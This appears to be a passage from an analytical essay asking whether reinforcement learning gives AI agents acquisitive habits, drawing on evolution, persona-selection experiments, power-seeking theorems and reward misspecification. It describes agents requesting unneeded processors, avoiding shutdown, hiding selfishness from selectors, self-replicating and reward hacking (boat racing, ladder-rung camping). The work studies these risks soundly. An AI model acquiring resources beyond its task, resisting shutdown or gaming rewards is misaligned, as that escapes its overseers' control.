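The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On the same questions labeled B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero, because Alice refuses those. Training on B instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy on A to zero. The model still had the knowledge it needed, since it could answer the same questions under the other label.

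(Accuracy on A might have been expected to double, as the probability of Alice did. Barzdukas and colleagues think it didn't because they tested the model by always taking its most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

The pattern held in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 46 to 92 percent on the trained label and fell from 44 percent to zero on the other. It also held when the researchers dropped the labels and used two different sets of questions. In another version, they replaced the names with languages. One policy reasoned in English and answered only A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. After training on B, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95 percent of A questions, up from 40 percent,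 and its accuracy on them fell from 55 to 11 percent. The reward did not favor Chinese, which spread because it came with the behavior that earned reward, much as a neutral gene variant can spread when it sits near a useful one on a chromosome. The request for processors that tends to precede careful checking would spread in the same way.

### Concentration and amplification

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyzed an idealized model, a weighted mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only the weights. They proved two results for plain gradient ascent. The first, *concentration*, is that the weight of every policy earning less than the maximum reward falls toward zero. The second, *amplification*, is that if two policies earn the maximum, the one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead as long as training continues.

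The second result is surprising because the leading policy is no better than its rival. The proof uses the quantity *v* = e^(−*y*) for each policy, where *y* is the policy's score, so a higher score means a smaller *v*. If two policies are equally good, the difference *c* between their values of *v* stays constant while both values shrink. The ratio of the leader's weight to its rival's is 1 + *c*/*v*, where *v* is the leader's value, so the ratio grows as *v* shrinks.

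Suppose a coding agent requests extra processors and solves the task on 40 percent of attempts, solves it without requesting them on 20 percent, and gives up on the other 40 percent. Both ways of solving it earn the same reward. Under the plain gradient, the ratio of solutions with the request to solutions without it grows from 2 to about 4 by the time the agent gives up on only 5 percent of attempts, and to about 8 by the time it gives up on 1 percent. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would stay at 2.

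Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the leader eventually takes all the weight, but in their model it does. The changes to the scores always add up to zero, so as the scores of the failing policies fall without limit, some other score must rise without limit. Only the leader's score can do so, because the differences in *v* are constant. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about correct answers under GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that GRPO preserves the ratios among correct answers apart from random drift. The disagreement arises largely because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training with the natural gradient, which conserves those ratios.

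Amplification could therefore make a useless request appear in nearly every attempt just because the successful attempts already tended to include it. But this requires each complete strategy to be a single choice with its own score. If the network decides whether to request processors separately from how to write the code, credit and blame for a useless request still cancel on average.

### More policies and changing dates

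Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether selection still worked with more competing policies. They created six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions under a different set of three labels and refused the rest. They trained the model on labels A, D and F. Only one policy answered questions under all three, and its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy reached about 60 percent on the trained labels and fell to zero on the others.

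They also labeled questions with years. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later. The imitation data was split 80, 15 and 5 percent among these policies, and the resulting model behaved like the 2024 policy 78 percent of the time. After reinforcement on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81 percent of the time. After further training on 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96 percent of the time. Each round taught the model to answer questions from the year it was trained on, but the model still tended to refuse questions from later years. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout.

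The first of those rounds includes a tie, because the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions from 2025. If they began in the 3-to-1 ratio of the imitation data and kept it, the 2025 policy would have ended with 75 percent. The observed 81 percent is higher, as amplification would predict, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The researchers describe their setup as small and artificial. They could make it more realistic in one way at a time, for example by removing the labels or the names, but found it hard to combine several such changes. They offer the results as proof that training can produce such failures, without claiming that it usually does. They call their mechanism a special case of the behavioral selection model, a broader account of which motives training favors. Most importantly for resource-acquiring habits, the researchers tied correct answers under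 one label to refusals under the other before reinforcement began. Their experiment therefore shows that reinforcement can select a whole bundle of behavior, but not that ordinary pretraining bundles competence with a habit of taking resources.

### Where the comparison fails

In the simplest use of the replicator equation, each situation would have its own population of actions, and selection in one would have no effect on another. A network's shared weights break down this separation. If an update strengthens response *y* to task *x* with advantage *A* and a small step size η, its effect on another response *y*′ to another task *x*′ is approximately

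$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A\; \nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x') \cdot \nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$$

The dot product measures how much the two responses depend on the same changes to the weights. Strengthening one response also strengthens the other if the dot product is positive, and weakens it if the dot product is negative. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses a similar analysis to study how training on one problem affects a model's answers to others. Alice is an example, since training on A questions changed the model's behavior on B questions it had never seen during reinforcement.

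Training one behavior in a language model can change others, much as one gene can affect several traits. An action's own reward is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to it. A habit of requesting processors might spread from programming to correcting spelling without being rewarded there, or training on an unrelated task might erase it.

Training also differs from evolution in how it produces change. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, and selection then sorts the results. A gradient specifies a direction for every parameter at once, so training can make billions of coordinated adjustments in a single step. The model still tries out actions by sampling them, but the gradient directs the changes to its weights. Because the same weights affect many actions, a change can also raise the probability of an action that the model has never tried, which can't happen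 under the replicator equation alone.

The most important difference for acquisition is that natural selection works by copying agents, while a training run changes the action probabilities of one network. Bouteiller and colleagues contrast learning with genetic evolution, which works through the replication and death of agents that do not learn. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, makes the related point that a strategy can disappear while the individual that used it remains. In a training run, actions compete only because their probabilities must add up to 1, so a gain for one is a loss for others. A squirrel that stores nuts can eat them in winter and raise more young, so the nuts help to spread the tendency to store them. In training, extra processors strengthen the request that obtained them only if the request goes along with a higher reward.

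## Does training share the conditions that made evolved animals acquisitive?

An inherited tendency to gather more food, hold a better territory or defend a nest can spread, as a squirrel's hoarding does, if it helps the animal's reproduction more than it harms it. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine* that instincts for self-preservation and obtaining resources tend to increase an animal's reproductive success, counting the help it gives to relatives, in "virtually all circumstances." The exceptions they mention are social insects that die defending the hive and parents that risk their lives for their young.

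Competition makes it worthwhile to take resources before they are needed. Suppose a jay finds a seed in autumn. Storing it lowers the bird's fitness by 0.1 units, the bird has a 30 percent chance of needing it in winter, and eating it then would add 1 unit. Storing the seed now gives an expected gain of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the jay instead returns only when it is hungry, and the seed is certain to still be there, the expected gain is 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27. If the seed has only a probability *q* of still being there, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.27*q*, so storing is better whenever *q* is below about 0.74. When many other jays are looking for seeds, selection therefore favors birds that take what they do not yet need, even if they don't know that winter is coming.

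Food and shelter have also been useful to animals in nearly every environment, so selection has favored seeking them for a very long time. It has not made animals insatiable, because gathering takes time and exposes an animal to predators, and at some point another seed isn't worth the effort and risk. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory that behavior serves to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst. On this theory, an appetite should fade once the animal has met the need. But some motives don't depend on a deficit. Animals that lack nothing will still work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain, and hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat.

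### What a training run lacks

Resources have no such general value in training, where they usually vanish when the attempt ends. A coding agent typically starts each attempt in a fresh copy of its environment. Any processors it acquired in the previous attempt are gone, and it gets no credit for having held them unless they improved its score.

An agent in training often has no rivals either. If nobody else will take a spare processor, *q* is 1 in the jay's calculation. Waiting until the processor is needed is then at least as good as taking it early, and better if requesting it has any drawback. This changes when developers train several agents in competition, or when other programs use the same machines. Extra resources are also useful in fewer situations. Almost every animal needs food, but many programming tasks need no more computing power than the agent already has.

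Acquisitive habits are more worrying in training than in nature because training may not limit them. An animal that gathers more than it needs spends time and energy and takes risks, which is why evolved appetites tend to have limits. But if an agent's reward doesn't depend on how many processors it uses, requesting unnecessary ones doesn't lower its reward.

### Selection among models

Natural selection might still act on AI if the competing individuals are whole models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it will. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three because companies and armies will use many different systems, developers will base new systems on old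 ones, and some systems will spread much more widely than others.

Hendrycks argued that natural selection usually favors selfishness, meaning behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A system will tend to last longer if a company can't easily switch it off. A system that gains influence and resources may serve its users better, so more people will adopt it.

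This argument predicts which models will become common, but it doesn't explain how training would make any one of them acquisitive. Lewontin's conditions loosely hold for the actions that compete within a single training run, but, like the replicator equation, they don't determine which variants succeed.

Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about populations of models. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats some evolutionary processes as much more Darwinian than others. Engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, make large changes at once and borrow ideas from their competitors. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of an animal's reproduction. Dog breeders produced meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive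 dogs or preventing them from breeding. Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions, but people selected dogs for different traits.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since breeders also produced fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality. A more serious problem for their argument is that breeders can select only for traits they notice. They quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Darwin also discussed unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they prefer. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model could spread an acquisitive habit in the same way.

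Suppose a developer tests two versions of a coding agent, only one of which habitually requests extra processors, and keeps the version that scores higher. If the habit has no effect on scores, the developer will keep the version with the habit half the time. If it raises the expected score by half the standard deviation of the random variation in each version's score, the developer will keep that version about 64 percent of the time. This is selection, but it requires a version that already has the habit, and it is slow compared with training because a developer chooses between versions far less often than the training program updates the weights.

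Boudry and Friederich's discussion of deception has a similar gap. A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness, but they reply that this argument risks being circular because it assumes the system is already selfish. Reinforcement during training could produce that initial selfishness. A model with a simple habit of acquiring resources would have no plan to hide it, but the habit could still persist if nobody tested for it.

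Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computing time and money. Natural selection might then take over, with grave danger for human societies, although Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems might direct their own evolution instead. Under natural selection, a system could use extra processors to run more copies of itself, just as a squirrel's nuts help to produce more squirrels. If training had accidentally left one model with a habit of acquiring resources, the habit would begin to spread because of the resources it brought in.

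### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, one of the researchers behind shard theory (the view that reinforcement builds up values tied to particular contexts), objects to the comparison between training and evolution. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and each person's values then formed through learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes researcher Steven Byrnes's similar view, which divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the rewards.

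On this view, a model's weights correspond to what a person learns, its reward function corresponds to the brain's reward circuits, and an ordinary training run has no counterpart to evolution. Pope concludes that researchers who want to predict a model's values should look mainly at how people learn theirs. He adds that a genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a modern neural network. Researchers can also study billions of people, each with a different history of rewards, whereas the human species evolved only once.

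Pope roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 percent of the evidence on how training shapes values, and human evolution 4 percent. He later added a note that he had come to give much more weight to results from machine learning itself.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares how often evolution and learning within a lifetime make updates. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Death then erases whatever the individual learned, apart from what culture passes on. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into one large run that changes the model's weights directly.

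If Pope is right, we can infer little about language models from the drives of squirrels and jays. But the claim about acquisitive habits doesn't depend on those animals, because it is about learning from reward. Pope writes that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. By that reasoning, a model that earned more reward when it gathered processors might well come to favor gathering them.

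### A search for useful rewards

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulations to show how an outer process can build a drive into a learning agent's rewards. They separated an agent's *fitness*, which they used to judge its whole life, from its *reward*, which it learned from. They let agents learn under each of thousands of reward functions and looked for the functions that led to the highest fitness.

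In the first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between worlds. Fitness rose by one for every step the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-only function also penalized thirst. The search therefore favored rewards that encouraged drinking, although water contributed to fitness only indirectly.

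The appetite also needed a limit. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but those agents drank so much that they didn't eat enough. The same trade-off limits appetites in nature.

In the second experiment, food was inside two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions that could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* gives the winners for worlds where closed boxes always held food:

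| Agent's situation | Best reward function | Best one based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

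The best reward function rewarded a hungry agent for opening a box, whether or not it went on to eat. Agents trained with it ran between the boxes, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running got them more food because the trip usually took less time than waiting. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

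The researchers also tried worlds where the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The winning reward function again favored opening boxes, so agents learned to open them before it was useful and could eat the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn after the food appeared that opening a box led to a meal.

This experiment separates an evolved drive from a reinforced habit. The outer search built a reward for opening boxes into the agent, so the agent opened them even when doing so had never led to food. An agent rewarded only for eating could also learn to open boxes, but only if food had followed when it opened them before. Singh and colleagues describe a similar difference in animals. The chance to explore keeps motivating them without any further link to food, while a signal that became rewarding only because it predicts food stops motivating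 them unless food keeps following it.

These results illustrate a mechanism but do not show how common it is. The researchers chose worlds where water and boxes always mattered, and they let the rewards depend on them. They also searched by testing every option on a list, without simulating inheritance or reproduction. (*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a design closer to nature, in which simulated agents inherit mutated versions of their parents' reward functions and die of hunger or old age.) The agents' lives were not divided into episodes, so the researchers measured success over each agent's whole lifetime.

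### Replies to Pope

Pope's comparison with human learning still involves evolution, because people learn from rewards that evolution gave them. A child who grabs every toy in the room might do so because of past rewards or an inborn liking for possessions. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope accepts that evolution biased the human learning process toward abilities that mattered for survival. If it also biased people toward acquisition, judging by human greed would lead us to overestimate how acquisitive a model would become from being rewarded for passing tests.

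Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, responded to Pope's 2023 essay in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope's essay was mainly about the "sharp left turn," a predicted jump in AI abilities that would make existing safety methods fail. Mowshowitz thought Pope's standard was too strict, because hardly any analogy would survive if every difference in mechanism ruled it out. He also argued that if humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, people would surely have become more confident that training gives a system the goal it is trained for, so the fact that humans don't strive for it must count as evidence against that idea.

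That argument gives some reason to think that learners adopt the goal of the process that shaped them, but much less reason to think that they become acquisitive. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Natural selection would have made animals acquisitive whether or not reinforcement learning does the same to models, so animals' acquisitiveness should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely models are to become acquisitive.

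Mowshowitz's other main point is harder to dismiss. If a learner's values depend on the details of its training, as Pope says, then developers who keep changing their models' data, training methods and abilities can't assume that the results will stay the same, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone should find this reassuring. Pope's objection removes one reason to expect acquisitive models without giving any reason to expect restraint.

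Another reply is that developers play the role of evolution, since they choose the reward functions that models learn from. Pope points out that their search is tiny compared with evolution's, because they can afford only a few large training runs. But a developer may not need a long search to find a reward for a useful intermediate step. Singh and colleagues found an appetite for water by testing 3,240 options, and an engineer could write such a reward by hand. Suppose a coding agent often fails because it runs out of memory, and its developer adds a small reward for securing enough memory before it starts. If the agent then completes more tasks, the developer has a good reason to keep the reward. The agent would then earn reward for acquiring a resource even on tasks that didn't need it, much as Singh's agents earned reward for opening empty boxes.

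## When does training reward the acquisition of resources?

A developer can reward acquisition directly, for example by adding a reward for securing memory. Training can also strengthen acquisition when the reward depends only on the finished work. For that to happen, resources have to improve results on enough of the training tasks, and the model has to try getting them occasionally. Each attempt at a task also has to last long enough for the resources to help, and they have to add more to the reward than getting them takes away.

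### Four conditions

Suppose extra processors raise a coding agent's chance of passing the tests by 0.2 on 30 percent of its training tasks and make no difference on the rest. If the agent requests them on every task, its average reward rises by 0.06. That is enough to strengthen a general tendency to request them, even though most of the requests don't improve its results.

Training reinforces a request for processors only if attempts that make the request tend to earn more reward than other attempts at the same task. An advantage compares an attempt's reward with what the model usually earns on that task. If the tasks that come with fast machines also happen to be easy, processors and reward will be correlated across the training set, but this correlation won't reinforce the request.

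Training also needs some attempts that acquire resources to compare with those that don't. If the agent requests processors once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has about a 6 percent chance of including a request, and a group of eight has less than a 1 percent chance. Language models probably try to acquire resources more often than agents that start from nothing, because the text they learned from includes many examples of programmers asking for bigger machines and saving passwords.

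Resources also take time to pay off. Suppose that gathering them takes *k* steps and then raises the agent's output per step by a fraction *b*. In an attempt that lasts *T* steps, gathering is worthwhile if

$$(1+b)(T-k) > T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > \frac{k(1+b)}{b}$$

If gathering resources takes 10 steps and raises output by half, the attempt has to last more than 30 steps for total output to increase. If gathering raises output by only a tenth, the attempt has to last more than 110. Some training methods also discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. In a task with no end, gathering that raises output by half increases the discounted total if it takes at most 40 steps when γ is 0.99, but at most three when γ is 0.9. Developers who give a language model one reward at the end usually don't discount it, so the main limit is the length of the attempt,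 and gathering is more likely to increase the reward in longer tasks.

The last condition, cost, also affects how indiscriminate the behavior becomes. For the agent whose requests help on 30 percent of tasks, the average change in reward compared with never requesting processors is:

| Cost of a request | Requests on every task | Requests only where they help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
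| 0.01 | +0.050 | +0.057 |
| 0.06 | 0 | +0.042 |

When requests carry no penalty, the agent gains no extra reward by learning which tasks need them. With a penalty of 0.01 per request, it gains only 0.007. At 0.06, requesting every time has no net benefit, but requesting selectively still increases reward. Training therefore seems most likely to produce a habit of acquiring resources when they are sometimes useful and requesting them carries almost no penalty.

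### Credit before the final reward

In a long attempt, a single reward at the end does little to pick out the request that helped. Many training methods therefore learn a *value estimate*, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from each situation. In PPO, this is the job of the second network, which researchers call the *critic*. After each step, the program can calculate the *temporal-difference error*:

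$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward for that step, *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the situation the agent left, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the one it entered. A positive error means the agent's prospects turned out better than the critic predicted. The program uses the error to correct the estimate and can also use it as an advantage to strengthen the action.

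Suppose an agent earns 0.8 on average after gathering supplies and 0.5 otherwise. If it gathers half the time, the estimated value of its starting point is 0.65. Without discounting, gathering produces an error of 0.8 − 0.65 = +0.15 as soon as the agent has the supplies, before it has done any of the work. Gathering gets the same credit on attempts that later fail, because the negative errors occur at later steps. If the program had used only the final result, gathering would have received +0.35 on each success and −0.65 on each failure. These also average +0.15, but with far more noise.

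Estimated value spreads backward from the reward. Suppose an agent gathers supplies, builds something and delivers it for a reward of 1. All the estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. After the first attempt, only the estimated value of having something to deliver has risen, to 0.5. After the second, the estimated value of having supplies has risen to 0.25. On the third attempt, gathering supplies earns credit immediately, although the reward is still two steps away.

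Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *conditioned reinforcement*. A signal that reliably comes before food can strengthen behavior by itself. Dog trainers use this when they pair a clicker with treats until the click alone works as a reward. For a model in training, getting processors could act like the click. The click loses its effect once the treats stop, and the estimated value of having resources likewise falls if they no longer improve results.

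The comparison doesn't fit language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic. A critic can also assign a high value to the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Similarly, a critic might assign a high value to having many processors on a task where they were useless. Training would then reinforce requests for them until experience corrected the estimate.

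However, the agent's behavior did not simply follow the critic's estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. Inspecting a critic therefore does not reliably reveal what the policy has learned.

### How often is acquisition the best policy?

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to show that power is useful for most goals, which would make it more plausible that resources help on many training tasks. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that always choose the best policy for their reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. They defined the power of a situation as the average reward an agent could obtain from there on, across many possible reward functions:

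$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

*V*\* is the value of the best policy for the reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present situation, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If every situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward shutdown carries. If the agent can choose between two situations and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3. With *n* such options, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

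The main proofs work by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either shut down or move to one of three situations where it can stay forever. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the other three situations makes going on best. Shutdown is therefore best in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of four different rewards. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result for environments with suitable symmetries. For most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open, and an agent that maximizes average reward tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

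In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to agents that are not optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will accumulate resources, but none of these theorems shows this. They also point out that developers don't pick reward functions at random. Their theorems, like Russell's coffee calculation, concern the best policy, which training may not produce. In a later note, TurnTrout calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as "specifying goals".

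Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the argument. They considered all the goals, or reward functions, that would make an agent's behavior in training optimal. The agent then meets a new situation, in which it can either shut down or go on to *n* other situations that it can keep revisiting. Training covered none of these outcomes, so swapping their rewards doesn't affect whether the agent's behavior in training was optimal. For each goal that favors shutdown, such swaps produce *n* that favor going on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown, or 90 percent if *n* is 9.

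The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picked this goal at random from all those that fit the training, and that the new situation can't lead back to anything familiar. Krakovna and Kramar list these as assumptions for future work to relax. The random choice is the hardest to accept, because a network's behavior in new situations depends on what it learned in old ones. A coding agent that has stopped work at the end of thousands of attempts will probably not treat stopping on an unfamiliar machine as if its value were a random number. The theorem also concerns an agent that chooses actions to achieve a goal, so it gives little information about habits.

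### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems support the claim that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. His first objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open, which is not the same as taking resources. He adds that wiping out human influence might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

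Counting reward functions also leaves out how people choose them. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts, most arrangements would favor one of the other three over helping. That gives us no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to attack her.

One of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same swapping argument shows that most reward functions favor going there. A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior, and the argument about shutdown fails too. If the agent would instead be drawn to Dreamland,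 developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

He also objects that the theorems use simple models to describe agents capable of overpowering humanity. These models leave out most of what sophisticated reasoning involves, and the agents in them have no moral understanding or motivation that might hold them back.

One of the models that Thorstad criticizes does deal with resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into regions, and an agent that can move resources between them. They proved that the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever this brings a net gain elsewhere. It will also strip a region it does care about if the gain exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and adds that a designer could simply give a high weight to the region where people live. Still, the model shows that the agent takes resources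 only when they yield more than it uses up in taking them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, using a framework that assumes nothing about an agent's goals. But he also proves that no notion of power that is independent of goals can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations we would need to know the agent's goals to predict its choice. Predictions made without that knowledge are better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which ordinary coding tasks don't offer.

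Thorstad's point about designers affects the claim about acquisitive habits, though much of his critique does not, because the claim requires neither a superhuman agent nor a catastrophe. The share of training tasks on which resources help depends on which tasks developers choose, so finding it requires examining those tasks rather than counting all possible reward functions.

### Many tasks, one goal?

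In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the rule of thumb that a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward, instead of assuming that goals are chosen at random. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks might repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. The paper compares this with people's desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors.

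More varied training normally breaks accidental correlations. If a model sees coins in many places, it is less likely to confuse coins with walls. But resources help for much the same reasons on very different tasks, so variety might strengthen the link between resources and reward. Ngo and colleagues add that the correlation need not be perfect, because a model could learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for cases where it doesn't apply.

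Rewarding many acts of acquisition doesn't necessarily give a model a single goal of acquiring resources. A coding agent could earn just as much reward with separate habits of requesting processors when tests run slowly, saving passwords it will need again, and clearing disk space before a large download. A reward for working code doesn't favor a general goal over these separate habits. If the agent later worked for an online shop, the habits would give it no particular reason to accumulate money.

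Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect broader goals. Goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. This shows that a network can generalize well beyond its training examples, but following instructions was the purpose of that training, whereas acquiring resources would usually be a small part of an attempt rewarded for something else.

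In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers whether a future AI might develop "a drive to accumulate resources" as an end in itself. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and concerns an imaginary system called Agent-3. Kokotajlo notes that such a drive is rather specific compared with all the other goals that might correlate with reward. The goals developers intend would also correlate with reward, so a model might learn those instead. He gave a 50 percent chance that goals that stand in for reward in training would feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior, and two colleagues gave 80 and 50 percent. These are guesses about the whole category, so the chance of a drive for resources in particular should be lower.

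When training tasks resemble one another, a model seems more likely to learn narrow habits than a general tendency to acquire resources. Narrow habits are less alarming but could still be a problem. For example, a model that saves every password it finds has an acquisitive habit, even if it doesn't try to gain other resources such as disk space.

### Paying for the means

A faulty reward function can make acquisition pay even when it prevents the agent from finishing the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small the fault can be, using an example with only three states:

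| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental state, with chance ε of success |
| Instrumental | −1 | Stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | *M* | Return to the common state |

The developer wants the agent to go around the cycle. If *M* is 20 and ε is 1/100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The average reward is therefore 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn.

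Suppose the reward function wrongly gives 1 for each step in the instrumental state. Under this faulty reward, the cycle averages 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state gives 1 per step. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore to go to the instrumental state and never leave, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

Any small reward above about 0.20 would have the same effect, even though the reward for reaching the goal is 20, because the agent can collect the small reward on every step but can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps. If ε were 1/15 instead, the cycle would take 17 steps and appear to yield 21/17, or about 1.24 per step, so a small reward of 1 would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger arises when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily return to states that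 merely lead to them.

They describe the fault as mixing up reward with value. The instrumental state is unpleasant in itself, but it is one step away from a reward of 20. Under the best policy, starting there is worth about 18.6 more than starting in the common state. A reward function of 90 percent true reward and 10 percent value would assign about 1 to the instrumental state, and 7 percent value would be enough to keep the agent there. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the best policy under the faulty reward is the worst under the true reward when *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

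Developers sometimes mix reward and value on purpose, since rewarding progress can speed up learning. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle the same few targets without ever finishing the race. Mixing can also happen by accident when a reward function is learned from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that leaves it better placed to succeed, but the standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that the method can learn value instead of reward if people take future prospects into account and each comparison covers a single step from the same starting point. A rater who likes to see a coding agent secure plenty of storage could therefore cause the learned reward function to reward acquiring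 storage.

This seems to have happened to agents trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agents had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. The learned reward was high as they moved up the ladder, and they stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem covers only the three-state example. Real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, and training may not find the best policy under a faulty reward.

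A critic also assigns a high value to the instrumental state, but this doesn't create the same trap. When training maximizes average reward, the program subtracts that average, *r̄*, from each step's reward:

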